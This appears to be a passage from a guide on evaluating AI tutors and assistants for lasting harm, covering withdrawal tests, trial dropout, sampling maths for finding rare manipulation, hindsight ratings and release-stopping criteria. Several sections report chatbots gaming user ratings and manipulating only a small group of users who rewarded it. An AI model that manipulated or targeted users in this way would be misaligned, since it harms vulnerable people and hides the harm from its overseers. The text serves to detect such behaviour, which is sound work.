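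Unequal dropout is harder to correct. Zhao and colleagues paid people $80 for completing a 14-day break from AI and $5.71 for a one-day break, which may explain why more of the 14-day group stayed. The researchers got similar results after weighting the data for dropout, but weighting can only correct for differences that researchers have recorded.

An evaluator should keep surveying people who stop using the tutor and pay them the same as those who continue. The analysis should include everyone in their original group. It should also show how badly the people who didn't answer the surveys would have to have done to reverse the result.

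### Taking the assistant away

An evaluator can check whether an assistant has taught a person or made them dependent by removing it and testing the person alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. On those three, the people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

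That comparison was biased against the AI group. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by asking GPT-5. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. In a second experiment, they checked everyone's ability before giving anyone access to AI. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared before the final test, in case losing any tool was disruptive. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

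People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that hints would have helped the first group.

For the homework tutor, a withdrawal test could work like this:

1. Test all students alone before they use the tutor.
2. Randomly assign them to the new tutor, the old tutor or ordinary lessons for a term.
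3. Remove both tutors and give every student new problems of the same kind.
4. Test them again a month later, still without the tutor.
5. Record how often they give up as well as how often they succeed.

To judge the tutor's effect, compare how its students score without it with how students who had ordinary lessons score. Suppose the tutor's students score 85 with it and 65 without it, while the other students score 55. The 20-mark drop doesn't mean the tutor did harm, because its students still do better alone than the others. If they scored 45 alone, the tutor would have left them worse off than ordinary lessons. The second test can show whether a low score on the first was a brief disruption or a lasting loss.

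Taking a break from AI can also reveal its social effects. The 625 participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues were regular ChatGPT users who mostly used it for practical tasks. Those who went 14 days without AI became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than those who stopped for one day. They also met more people in person, and their working time did not change significantly. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and they also felt more competent, which they had not at the end of the break. Participants knew how long their break would be and had all agreed to be paid to give up AI, so the result may not apply to every user.

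Missing an assistant isn't proof of harm, since people also miss good teachers. Comparing the assistant with another daily activity helps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. For lonely users, the evaluator should announce when access will end and arrange support, because losing the assistant suddenly could hurt them.

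### Finding manipulation of a small group

Some of the chatbots that learned to game users' ratings behaved badly only with the 2% of users who rewarded it. If 2% of conversations contain manipulation, an evaluator who reads $n$ random transcripts has a chance of $1-0.98^n$ of seeing at least one case. This reaches 95% at 149 transcripts. If the judge recognises only a share $q$ of the cases, and a share $p$ of conversations contain them, the number needed is

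$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-pq)}.$$

With $p=0.02$ and $q=0.5$, that is 299 transcripts. If only one conversation in a thousand contains manipulation, the same judge needs 5,990.

If even a perfect judge finds nothing in 149 transcripts, the rate is probably below 2%, but it could still be 1%, which would mean 1,000 cases a day across 100,000 daily conversations. Among 299 transcripts, the judge in the example would catch about three real cases. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless transcripts, it would raise about three false alarms, so a person has to read every transcript it flags.

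These calculations treat each transcript as independent, which isn't true if many come from the same few users. Manipulation may also become visible only over several sessions, as with the tutor that gradually discourages students. It is better to sample users at random and read each one's full history.

One bad transcript also looks like an ordinary mistake, so the evaluator has to compare groups to recognise targeting. Suppose the tutor manipulates 20% of a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users, and nobody else. A random sample of 300 users would contain about one case. A sample of 150 vulnerable users and 150 others would contain about 30, all in the vulnerable group.

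The same problem affects average outcomes. If an assistant lowers well-being by a full standard deviation in 2% of users, the average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that drop would take about 39,000 people in each arm of a trial, whereas a trial of only those vulnerable users would need about 16 in each arm.

It is hard to know whom to include. People with addictions, users in distress and very heavy users are obvious groups, but the model may respond to a cue that nobody expected. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the main effects of flattery in their three-week trial weren't concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. Evaluators therefore need random samples as well as chosen groups. They should begin with simulations and conversations that users have agreed to share, since exposing vulnerable people to a model that may manipulate them would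 be hard to justify.

### Asking people later

Evaluators can also use hindsight feedback, with a delay that matches how long the benefit is supposed to last. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single chatbot session and used distress seven days later as its main outcome. To test a claim that an AI tutor teaches lasting skills, evaluators need ratings collected months later.

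Later ratings still have limits because people forget what the assistant did, unhappy users may not reply, and a student can't know what mark they would have got with another tutor. Enjoyment also isn't evidence of benefit. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, though four weeks of AI use didn't discernibly improve their health. Comparing later ratings between randomly assigned groups is safer than asking users to estimate how much the assistant helped.

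Before the trial, the evaluator could ask students to write down which changes in themselves they would welcome. After a few weeks without the tutor, the students could reread what they wrote and then say whether they endorse how they have changed.

Their answers may still reflect the tutor's influence. Kirk and colleagues found that using relationship-seeking AI made people want more AI companionship in future, so those people might sincerely approve of relying on it. But a student who has given up algebra for a job they love may have good reasons to reject their earlier goals. If the early and later answers disagree, the evaluator should find out why before counting the change as harm.

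### Findings that should stop a release

The evaluator should set limits for acceptable results before seeing the data, when there is less pressure to excuse a bad result. Any result outside those limits should stop the release until the developer has fixed the problem and repeated the test.

| Finding | Reason to stop |
|---|---|
| Users do worse alone than the comparison group, by more than the agreed limit | The assistant is reducing an ability it was supposed to build |
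| Ratings or return visits rise while the main outcome falls | Training has probably found a way to please users without helping them |
| The benefit appears only with the simulators used in training | The model has probably learned those simulators' habits |
| Manipulation is more common in one group, even if it is rare overall | The model may be choosing targets, and wider use would expose more of them |
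| The model repeatedly encourages serious harm when testers replay a case | A good average can't compensate the people it injures |
| Plausible assumptions about missing participants reverse the result | The trial hasn't shown a benefit |
| The company can't follow users or restore the old model | It couldn't detect or undo harm that appears later |

Some problems justify limiting a release rather than blocking it. For instance, if only the voice version increases dependence, the company could release just the text version. If students perform worse without the tutor or are sad to lose it, the company should test further, but that isn't enough to block a release.

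### After release

None of the trials in the table had people use a chatbot for more than four weeks, so effects that take a school year to develop can appear only after release. A company should release a new version to a few schools first and randomly keep some users on the previous version for as long as the claimed benefit is supposed to take to appear. With 100,000 users and 5% of them on the old version, it could detect an average difference as small as about 0.04 standard deviations if everyone answered a survey. If only a fifth answered, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.09, and those who answered might not be typical.

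Automatic classifiers can search far more conversations than people can read. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, a classifier judged that the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. The researchers suggest that the voice may have cut people off before they finished speaking. Voice users still had slightly better outcomes than text users for the same amount of use. A company using such classifiers needs people to check a sample of unflagged conversations too, or it can't tell how many cases the classifiers miss.

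Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a company tests one measure every month at the 5% level and nothing changes, it has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can use a stricter threshold for routine checks and investigate warnings with new data, but it shouldn't wait for statistical certainty when a warning involves serious harm. The company should repeat the withdrawal and targeting tests after every substantial update, because old results may not apply to the new model.
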